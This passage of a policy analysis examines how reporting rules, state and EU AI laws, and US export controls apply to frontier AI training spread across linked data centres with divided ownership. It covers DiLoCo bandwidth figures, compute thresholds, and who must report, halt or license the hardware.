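The alternative is to exchange less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only then shares how its copy has changed. A Google team extended this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site sends its changes in pieces, a central program combines them, and the sites continue training without waiting for one another. For a model with 5 billion weights, the team calculated how fast the links would have to be, in gigabits a second, to keep the chips computing 95% of the time:

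| Sites and time per step | Ordinary method | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 sites, 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 sites, 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 sites, 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 sites, 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model on eight groups of chips across the United States, at about the speed of a single site. Google DeepMind (2026) says the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. The ordinary method was more than 10 to 20 times slower on the same links, though the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because it had not reserved extra capacity. Any loss in quality seems small. In a separate test with 9 billion weights, the new method averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for the ordinary one, and 55.3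 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. The leading models are far larger, and these results may not carry over fully to them.

This makes bandwidth an unstable legal boundary. Suppose a law treated two sites as one cluster if the link between them could carry more than 100 gigabits a second. A US reporting order of 2023, since rescinded, used that figure in describing the clusters it covered. Two sites could train the same model in ways that need very different bandwidths. With the ordinary method, they would need 113 gigabits a second for one-second steps and 23 for five-second steps. With Decoupled DiLoCo, they would need less than 2. The law would count them as one cluster in the first case and as two in the others.

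A lower threshold would cover unrelated sites, since 100 gigabits a second is already a typical capacity for one link at the edge of a data centre, according to Cankaya and colleagues. The right threshold would also depend on the model. One with a trillion weights, 200 times as many as the model in the table, would have to exchange roughly 200 times as much data.

A more durable test would be whether chips at both sites are updating the same model as part of the same job. It works for any distance between sites and any training method. However, an inspector cannot tell from the cables whether the test is met, and the answer could change from week to week on a network like the one described in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which moves pre-training, fine-tuning and other work among sites as needed. Any legal definition, including the one for linked data centres in the American export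 rule, has to address both problems.

Microsoft can see a whole run of this kind because it operates both sites, but neither operator in the two-site example can. Each would calculate 1.6 × 10^26 operations for its half of a run that used 3.2 × 10^26. If a legal threshold fell between those two figures, neither operator's report would include the run, as with the 100,000-chip threshold. The operator at Site A would notice data going to Site B, but if the developer had encrypted it, the operator could not tell training updates from backup copies. The telecoms carrier would know only how much data passed and between which addresses. Research institutions that pool their chips have a similar problem, with firewalls and software that "no single operator controls" (*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, 2026).

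### Halting the run and securing the machines

A site owner can cut the power to its building, whatever its contracts allow, but this would stop every customer's work there. The cluster operator can suspend a single customer's account. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because operators already do it. They found that operators could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

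Whether one operator can stop a run across two sites depends on the training method. In ordinary training, the chips all wait for one another, so either operator could halt the whole run by switching off its own half, at least until the developer rearranged the job. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to avoid such interruptions, so if one site drops out, the others continue, and the missing site catches up when it returns. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips in eight groups, some part of the system was running essentially all the time despite constant hardware failures. An operator with a legal duty to stop such a run could not do it alone. Switching off the central program would not stop it either, because each site can go on training its own copy of the model.

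The developer can stop the whole training run because it controls the software at every site. It also saves copies of the model during training, so if an operator or site owner halts the run, the developer may be able to resume it from the last copy on other chips. An order to stop would therefore have to bind the developer as well, or it might only delay the run.

Responsibility for security is also split. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider usually protects the premises, updates the chips' built-in software, separates customers from one another and defends the network, while the customer controls who can use its accounts and protects its own data. If the provider rents its building, the landlord would normally guard the perimeter. Heim and colleagues write that even if everyone follows good practice, these measures are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

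The table assumes that a different company fills each role and that the run covers two sites with different operators.

| Party | Know the total computing | Know the purpose | Halt the job | Secure the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site owner | Rough estimate for its own building | May detect that training is under way | Its own site only, by cutting power to every customer | Building and perimeter |
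| Chip owner | Upper limit for its own chips | No | Only through the lease, usually after a default | Only through conditions in the lease |
| Cluster operator | Good estimate for its own site | Can usually tell training from inference, but not what the model is for | Its own site; the whole run only if the method needs every site | Server halls, built-in software, network and separation of customers |
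| Developer | Yes, across all sites | Yes | Yes, at every site | Its accounts, data and model, but not the machines |

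## Reporting rules and developer laws that touch computing clusters

An authority can learn about a training run from whoever holds the computing cluster or from whoever trains the model. In 2023 and 2024 the US government tried both, with one reporting duty for holders of large clusters and another for developers of powerful models. The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union regulate models and put their duties on the developer.

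### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A separate clause required companies developing powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests.

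Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting rule covered a cluster only if it met three conditions. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", be connected by a network of over 100 gigabits a second, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The first condition excluded any cluster that reached 10^20 only by joining two data centres.

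BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs export controls, began in January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models. A financing company that owned chips but developed no models would not have been surveyed, although the order's wording covered it.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). US persons would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with networking above 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. The same would have applied if they planned to do either within six months.

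Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the network speed threshold rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS also dropped the single-data-centre condition, which matters more for shared clusters. The higher threshold makes little difference inside a modern AI hall, because H100 servers usually have 400-gigabit network cards. For linked sites, it could determine whether they count as one cluster or two.

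The proposal did not make clear how the speed test applied to long-distance links. The rule referred to "data center networking", while BIS's explanatory notes referred only to "networking", which more easily covers fibre between cities. BIS also did not say whether to measure each cable separately or all of them together. Four parallel 100-gigabit links would fail the test if measured separately but pass if measured together.

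Neither text imposes any duty as of December 2026. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but the entry relies on a copy from November 2024 and does not show whether BIS later withdrew the rule. Even a final rule would not have created an approval requirement. The law firm Steptoe (2024) notes that BIS could have collected information about a company's safeguards but could not have required the company to change them.

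### Who possesses a rented cluster

The proposal did not define "possession", although it defined "company", "model weights" and "knowledge", the last of which does not appear in its reporting duties. Lawyers use "possession" to mean either physical custody of a thing or the right to control it, and in a shared cluster one company can have custody while another has the right to control.

At Abilene this would hardly have mattered. Oracle buys and runs the chips, so it would have reported the cluster, and OpenAI would have reported the training. At Lake Mariner it is harder to tell who would have had to report. AI XPV Platform, the financing company, acquired the racks there and probably owns them. Anthropic leases them, and a lease normally gives the tenant the right to possession. Fluidstack rents the hall they stand in and may have custody. All three could have owed a report on the same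 racks, or each could have assumed that the duty was another's.

The law firm Dorsey (2024) noticed part of this problem. It wrote that if an American company let a foreign customer use a cluster, BIS might question the company about a cluster that "may or may not be in the possession" of that company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have had a simpler arrangement in mind. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the duty as one for leading AI developers and cloud providers. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". A financing company without engineers does not fit that description, but it fits the word "acquiring" better than any other company at the site, so the wording was probably broader than BIS intended.

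The change from "possess" in the order to "coming into possession" in the rule also matters when chips change hands, because it ties the duty to notify to gaining possession rather than continuing to have it. If a lease passed to a new company after a default, that company would have had to notify BIS. The previous holder would only have had to affirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report, and would have had no express duty to name its successor.

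After a notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, the results of safety tests, and other safety or national security matters. No topic specifically covered the cluster's location, although the order had required companies to report it. A chip owner would therefore have received questions mainly about a model it had never seen, and could perhaps have answered that it had no such information. Dorsey suggested that companies might use contract terms to secure the data they needed.

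The proposal had no procedure for joint reports. A company could not notify BIS on behalf of the others or rely on another company's notice. The definition of "company" included "any other organized group of persons", so BIS might have been able to treat a consortium as one company. But the duty to report fell on each "covered U.S. person", which was defined separately.

That definition included the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention their subsidiaries, as both Steptoe and Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) observed. An American group would therefore have had to report overseas chips it held through a branch, but might not have had to report the same chips if it held them through a foreign subsidiary.

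The penalties were small for an industry of this size. Dorsey wrote that BIS could impose civil penalties for a failure to report. Winston & Strawn wrote that BIS could issue subpoenas and that wilful failures carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, but the firm doubted the rule would have had much effect. A $10,000 fine would not worry a company buying 60,000 H100s, though the threat of prison might worry the person who had to sign the notice.

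### Applying the thresholds to the two sites

An H100 can do about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. The 60,000 chips at each site in the running example therefore have a theoretical maximum of 5.9 × 10^19 operations a second. The two sites together have a maximum of 1.19 × 10^20, so only the combined figure exceeds 10^20.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which developers have used for some training calculations. At that speed, each site can perform 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second and passes the threshold alone. Neither the order nor the proposal specified a number format. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the 8-bit figure, since the H100 can train in that format, but a company that preferred not to report could have defended using the 16-bit figure.

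The proposal did settle two other points. It counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, as the figures above do. If that counted as one, even the linked sites would be under the threshold in 16-bit operations. The proposal also excluded sparsity, a technique that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The order did not exclude it, so a company using the advertised 16-bit figure would have found each site over the order's threshold. The table excludes sparsity and shows who would have had to report a cluster.

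| Text | Counting 16-bit operations | Counting 8-bit operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order | Nobody | The holders at each site, separately |
| 2024 proposal, link of 300 gigabits a second or less | Nobody | The holders at each site, separately |
| 2024 proposal, link above 300 gigabits a second | Unclear, because no company holds the whole cluster | The holders at each site; unclear who reports the linked cluster |

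Under the 8-bit count, the second operator would have sent one notice for Site B, because it both bought and runs the chips there. At Site A, the financing company acquired the chips and the cluster operator arguably came into possession of them, so both might have sent notices. If both did, an official adding up the three notices would have counted 180,000 chips instead of 120,000, unless BIS had asked for enough detail to show that the two Site A notices covered the same chips.

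With the 16-bit count and a fast link, the linked cluster is over the threshold, but no company clearly has to report it. The financing company acquired only half of the cluster, and the second operator acquired the other half. The developer is probably the best candidate, since it was arguably "developing" a cluster when it had the two halves joined. But "developing" could also mean building the hardware, which the developer did not do. Each company's lawyer could reasonably have advised it not to report.

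With the same count and a slower link, no cluster report would be due, even if the sites were training one model together. In Google's tests, such training worked over links far slower than 300 gigabits a second.

In each of these cases, BIS would still have learned of the run from the developer, because over 90 days the run would use 3.2 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the threshold for reporting a training run. BIS could then have asked the developer where the run was taking place. The duty to report training runs would thus have covered most of the gap in the duty to report clusters, provided that the developer was a US person.

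A foreign developer renting both sites from abroad would not have been one. The order called for a separate rule to cover that situation, under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers' large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed customer checks, but it appears never to have become final. In a joint letter with other trade associations, CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, objected that providers "do not readily have access" to information such as customers' AI training practices. The associations also asked how the rule would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about customers without legal process.

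### What commenters asked BIS to change

The trade associations that commented on the September proposal wanted fewer reports and clearer instructions. CCIA said in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the duties were unclear for a cluster that a company had already reported and was still operating. It wanted companies to be able simply to confirm that such a cluster was still in operation. SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, asked whether clusters "in continuous use" needed ongoing reports, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024).

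BIS said in its explanatory notes that a company would keep filing as long as it met the reporting requirements. But the rule's wording described events, such as acquiring a cluster, and a company that bought its chips two years ago is not acquiring them now.

CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS to adopt a consistent method of counting computation, and both cited principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SIIA describes these as a way to calculate how much computation models require. Adopting them might not have settled whether a cluster's maximum speed should be a 16-bit or an 8-bit figure, and the two-site example depends on that choice.

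None of the three associations asked who should report when several companies held parts of the same cluster. The Chamber came closest when it listed the teams within one organisation that would have to contribute to each report, including those that manage computing infrastructure, build and test models, and forecast customers' needs. At a shared cluster, these teams would belong to different companies, and contracts would forbid some of them to share the information.

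The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), which called for more reporting, recognized divided ownership most clearly. It noted that training chips are "often not owned or directly controlled" by the companies that use them, and it proposed a national register of large clusters. Chip makers would report large sales, data centres would report the chips they held, and developers would report the hardware they had used. In the example, BIS could have compared the chip maker's report of selling 60,000 chips to the financing company with the reports from the sites and the developer. The overlap would have helped BIS check the reports, as long as they identified the chips well enough to be matched.

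However, the institute based its register on the definition in the 2023 order, including the single-data-centre condition. The register would have listed Sites A and B separately or, if performance were counted in 16-bit operations, not at all. The institute suggested in a footnote that 10^19 operations a second might be a better threshold, because a cluster at 10^20 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 11 days. At 10^19, which is about 10,000 H100s, both sites would have to register however performance was counted. A developer could still stay below the threshold by spreading the same 120,000 chips across more, smaller sites, but it would need at least 12.

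MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked BIS to add a fifth set of questions about clusters themselves, covering their location, chips, connections, power use, customers, and the share of their work that was training. MIRI acknowledged that cluster providers would then need to know what their customers were doing. Heim and colleagues found that operators can probably tell training from other work for large jobs without reading a customer's code.

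MIRI also wanted companies to describe how and where a cluster could be shut down and which staff could authorise it. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the power took three hours because there was no universal cut-off. This information would have been particularly useful for shared clusters such as Lake Mariner, whose published contracts do not specify who may cut the power.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, pointed out that it is also often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model that many people have developed together.

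### California's attempt to bind the cluster operator

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed the following month, would have placed duties on "a person that operates a computing cluster". A landlord or financing company would not have had to comply unless it also ran the machines, which avoided most of the problems that possession raises. At Lake Mariner, the duties would have fallen on Fluidstack, or on Anthropic if Anthropic runs the racks itself.

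When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to identify the customer, establish the business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to keep records and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using. The developer separately had to be able to shut down its own training and models, so the bill gave this duty to both of the parties best placed to carry it out.

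SB 1047 covered clusters with networking above 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. It did not require the machines to be in one data centre, but it did not specify who counted as the operator when two companies each ran half of a cluster. Measured in 16-bit operations, neither operator's half in the example met the capacity threshold alone.

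Two of the bill's thresholds were also mismatched. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At 34% of peak speed, Site A alone could reach 10^26 operations in about eight weeks. Yet on the 16-bit count, its operator would not have had to check the customer, because the site's maximum speed of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second was below the bill's threshold for clusters. A slower cluster can do as much work as a faster one if it runs for longer, so a limit on speed cannot reliably identify clusters that can exceed a limit on total computation.

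The governor vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. California's next bill left out the customer checks, although they were not the reason for the veto.

### Laws that address only the developer

That next attempt was SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. The total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the same developer. The law applies regardless of who owns the chips, how many sites there are or how fast the link between them is, so it covers the two-site run without any argument about possession. The only cluster the law mentions is CalCompute, a public cluster that a state consortium is to plan.

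SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. When a developer rents its hardware, the operators control much of that protection, but the law does not require them to provide it. The developer has to obtain it by contract, and a developer renting from a much larger cloud company may have little power to negotiate.

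Incident reports have a similar weakness. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The theft of weights counts if it leads to death or injury. Suppose intruders copied the weights from Site B and the second operator noticed first. The law would not require that operator to tell the developer or the state, and the 15 days would not begin until the developer found out. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of developers, so an engineer at Site B who warned the authorities could not rely on them.

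New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model and shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps only if the developer hears about the incident quickly, so an operator's contractual duty to notify the developer may determine how soon the state learns of a break-in.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds yearly independent audits of large developers. An auditor can examine the developer's own records, but evidence about locks, staff access and firmware at Sites A and B belongs to the two operators. The developer would presumably have to write the auditor's access into its contracts with them. If an operator refused, the developer's audit would be incomplete.

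The EU AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model or has it developed and places it on the European market under its own name. A company that commissioned a model could therefore be the provider even if it neither wrote the training software nor rented the chips. When a consortium develops a model, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself can be the provider. This resembles naming a lead applicant, except that the lead is responsible for the model rather than the cluster.

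Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or of learning that it will. At 34% of peak speed, the two-site run would pass it in about three days and reach the American figure of 10^26 in four weeks. The provider must also document the computation, time and energy used in training. The provider can count the computation without outside help, but it would need data from the operators or site owners to report measured energy use. If the energy use is unknown, the Act allows an estimate based on the computation.

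Unlike the American laws, the Act expressly extends the developer's security duty to hardware. The provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that owns no equipment is thus responsible for the security of machines in other companies' buildings, but the Act gives it no right to enter those buildings or inspect the machines. Developers therefore have a strong reason to negotiate such rights before signing a lease, though this does not help much with leases already signed.

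These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information from the provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it from the market. It cannot use these powers to order the operator at Site A to suspend a training run.

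## Export licences for AI chips and linked data centres

US export law, unlike the AI laws of California or the European Union, puts duties on companies that hold the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its remote access rule on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for some uses of AI chips in foreign data centres, even when the chips are already installed. It took effect at once as an interim final rule, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

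The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS. It responds to a workaround that companies had found for an earlier rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies could apparently rent computing power abroad from chips they could not buy, and Malaysia and its neighbours became leading importers of AI chips.

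### What triggers a licence

A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The requirement also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country.

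The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. Abilene, Hyperion and Lake Mariner therefore do not need this licence, whoever their customers are.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

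989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of a group of chips, so 759 H100s pass the threshold with a total of 12,010,416. National Law Review uses a slightly higher figure of 15,832 per chip and arrives at 758 chips, or 95 servers. The difference is presumably due to rounding.

TPP avoids the argument about number formats that the 2024 reporting proposal left open. Halving the number of bits doubles an H100's speed, so its TPP is almost the same in either format.

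The threshold is low for a modern cluster, because 759 chips are about 1.3% of a site with 60,000 H100s. However, the rule counts only the computing power that restricted companies receive, so a site of that size with no such customers would count as zero.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts chip access for an unrestricted customer that is training models for a restricted company or providing models to one. Suppose a French developer is training a model on 120,000 H100s at two foreign sites, and a month into the run it agrees to supply the model to a Chinese bank. The whole run might then count, at about 1.9 billion TPP, even though neither operator has a new customer. The operators would have to learn about the bank from the developer.

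An exception covers computing used only to recommend products or content, for example by online shops and social networks. It does not cover systems that generate new content. The supplier must file details with BIS to use the exception.

### Who applies before the chips are shipped

The supplier applies for the licence before shipment. According to a Greenberg Traurig advisory on Mondaq, written before the new rule, the exporter of record must seek the licence or, for a shipment from a third country, the re-exporter must. This part of the rule works fairly well for a shared cluster because each shipment has an identifiable sender, however many companies are involved at the destination.

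A supplier's duty depends on what it knows, and export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. To show that it did not know of a restricted use, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is "unable to provide" enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use and must resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before it ships. A data centre that keeps its customers secret will therefore have trouble buying chips, even though it may face no penalty for the secrecy itself.

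This is harder at a site like Site A in the running example. The supplier sells to the financing company, which may know only that it leases the chips to the cluster operator. The site owner may know only its tenant. The operator knows that it serves the developer, and the developer knows whom the model is for. The supplier may therefore depend on information that has passed through two or three companies. A company that does not know the answer can delay the shipment as much as one that refuses to give it.

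A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that a later restricted use will need one. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e) of the export regulations. According to Jones Day, the supplier must also explain that the company using or transferring the chips for that purpose must get the licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the supplier must give this notice in writing and refer to BIS's guidance on checking customers.

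At Site A, the notice might go to the financing company, which does not choose the customers. Its lease of the chips to the operator may count as a transfer, in which case it would have to give the operator the same warning. A sensible lessor would include the warning in the lease anyway.

A separate requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. A shipment is exempt if the final consignee or end user is an American-headquartered company or a subsidiary of one, and if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties and the quantity of chips. If a Malaysian financing company bought chips for an American operator, the exemption could depend on which of them counted as the consignee or end user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the threshold for restricted customers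 has no exemption for American companies.

### Who applies when the customers change

Unusually, the rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts using them to serve restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though nobody has moved the chips.

Lawyers describe the applicant differently. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) names "the owner, operator, or other party making the transfer". WilmerHale reads the duty as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Katten both note that it does not matter whether the current holder was a party to the original shipment.

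These accounts agree that the duty moves with the chips instead of staying with the exporter, but they do not settle who should apply for the licence when one company owns the chips and another runs them. At Site A, it should probably be the cluster operator, which signs up the customers and so makes the change. But the financing company owns the chips and could be "responsible for" them in WilmerHale's sense, particularly if its lease gives it a say over who uses them. Dechert evidently does not regard the answer as obvious, since it advises companies to work out early which party should obtain the licence and to check how their contracts divide the risk of delay.

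WilmerHale's broad reading would help BIS after a violation, since BIS could pursue whichever company was within its reach and able to pay. The reading would be less helpful in getting a company to apply for a licence beforehand, because each could reasonably expect another to do it.

Export violations carry far larger penalties than the $10,000 fine under the 2024 reporting proposal. According to the Greenberg Traurig advisory, civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties can include up to 20 years in prison. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the chip-making equipment they had illegally shipped to China, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

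### Landlords that only house servers

A landlord that provides a building, power and cooling is the least natural applicant for either kind of licence, because it neither ships chips nor rents out computing power. But Greenberg Traurig warns that such companies can no longer assume export law does not concern them. Even a foreign landlord may be liable if a tenant or subtenant brings restricted chips or sanctioned users into its building.

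A site owner's liability is clearest when it knows something is wrong. Export law forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If the owner of Site A learned that its tenant was serving a restricted company without a licence and then rented the tenant another hall for the same work, the owner could be liable even though it had never needed a licence itself.

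It is less clear whether a landlord that knows nothing has any duty under the remote access rule. On WilmerHale's reading, that would depend on whether the landlord possesses the hardware. A landlord that holds the keys to a server hall has some physical control over the machines, but it normally has no right to use them and no way to log in. It would be odd to make the landlord apply for permission to serve a customer it had never dealt with. The rule probably does not require that, but the law firms' accounts do not rule it out.

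A landlord can reduce the risk through its lease. Katten recommends that owners, operators and lenders screen customers, ban restricted use and resale by contract, and reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A site owner could ask for the same rights against the operator. The owner would then have a duty to respond to what it found, which some landlords may prefer to avoid, but without those rights its tenant might be unable to get its chips.

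### Two linked sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" taken together. WilmerHale describes these as separate data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and Holland & Knight describes them as sites that operate as a single pooled resource. BIS, as quoted in National Law Review, includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so the sites do not need a dedicated cable between them.

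These accounts mention no minimum bandwidth or distance. That is an advantage over the 2024 reporting proposal, because developers can now train one model over fairly slow links, but it makes the boundary less certain. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole, while Katten uses *or* instead of *and*. Katten's wording might cover two sites that only stored each other's backups, and Morrison Foerster's might exclude two sites training the same model if each always did a fixed share of the work. The words "as a unified whole" make both results less likely, and a joint training run probably qualifies under either version.

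Suppose that Sites A and B are both in Norway and that their operators rent some H100s to restricted companies:

| H100s rented to restricted companies | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 at Site A, none at Site B | 6.33 million | No |
| 800 at Site A, none at Site B | 12.66 million | Yes |
| 400 at each site, sites not linked | 6.33 million at each | No |
| 400 at each site, sites linked | 12.66 million together | Yes |

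In the last case, neither operator passes the threshold alone. Suppose the operator at Site A rented its 400 chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in January, and the second operator rented another 400 to the same subsidiary in March. The January contract needed no licence, but the March contract took the total over 12,000,000, so the second operator has the stronger duty to apply.

The first operator's position is more awkward because its chips are now part of a linked group that exceeds the threshold, although it has done nothing new. One could argue that the chips' use has changed from permitted to restricted, so the first operator also needs a licence. One could also argue that an operator cannot make a transfer by doing nothing. The second argument would be much weaker if the operator renewed its contract in April, knowing about Site B. The law firms describe no procedure for deciding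 which operator should apply or for letting them apply together.

Under the rule, BIS could settle a particular case by notifying one of the companies that it needs a licence for specified items. But BIS would first have to find out about both contracts.

Each operator knows about its own 400 chips, but only the customer is sure to know the total. Operators could require the customer to declare all the computing power that it and its affiliates rent at linked sites, and to keep that declaration up to date. But a customer that did not want its operators to apply for a licence would have a reason to understate the figure.

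Katten advises companies to track the computing power that each customer group receives across linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Both suggestions are sensible for a company with several sites of its own. But two independent operators would have to exchange information about their customers, and as competitors they would probably be reluctant. If neither knew about the other's contract, both might supply the chips in good faith without applying to BIS for a licence.

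It is also not entirely clear whose computing power the operators should add up. If the 400 chips at each site went to two unrelated Chinese companies, the total would probably still count, because the rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural. But Katten describes the threshold as an amount supplied to "a" restricted company.

A customer might even link the data centres itself. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s at each of 12 unconnected sites, which puts each site just below the threshold. If the company then uses its own software to run one job across all 9,000 chips, the sites may have become linked data centres with a combined supply of 142 million TPP. The operators might not know this. Because the licence requirement depends on knowledge, they might have broken no rule, at least until somebody told them.

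### Existing customers and doubts about the legal basis

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. More importantly, WilmerHale notes, the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

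An export licence is permission to do something that the export regulations otherwise forbid. For new shipments, the forbidden act is sending the chips, and when customers change, it is the deemed transfer. But if a data centre received its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is shipping anything and the use has not changed, so it is hard to say what the data centre would be doing unlawfully on 18 February. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule includes a warning that a data centre without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This suggests the real sanction may be difficulty getting more chips.

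BIS also now says that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered cases in which such a company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's total computing power. It is encouraging companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

The older test covers different data centres from the new one. A restricted company that rents 501 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre has more than half of its computing power but is well below 12,000,000 TPP. One that rents 800 of 60,000 is above 12,000,000 TPP but has just over 1% of the total. An operator has to check both tests, and for the older one it needs to know the whole data centre's computing power. If several operators share the building, it might again have to ask a competitor.

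BIS also may not have had the authority to issue all of the new rule. It used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export regulations, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which Congress has not passed. From that support, WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the change. BIS's strongest answer is probably that it regulates the use of chips that remain subject to American law after export, not computing services as such. That argument is stronger for a new shipment or a change of use than for a service that has continued unchanged.

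### The abolished programme for vetting data centres

BIS had previously tried vetting the data centre itself. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which took effect on 2 October 2024. A validated end user is a foreign company that American officials have checked in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a new licence each time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded* explains that data centres would first have to meet strict physical and computer security standards, and exporters would then need fewer individual licences.

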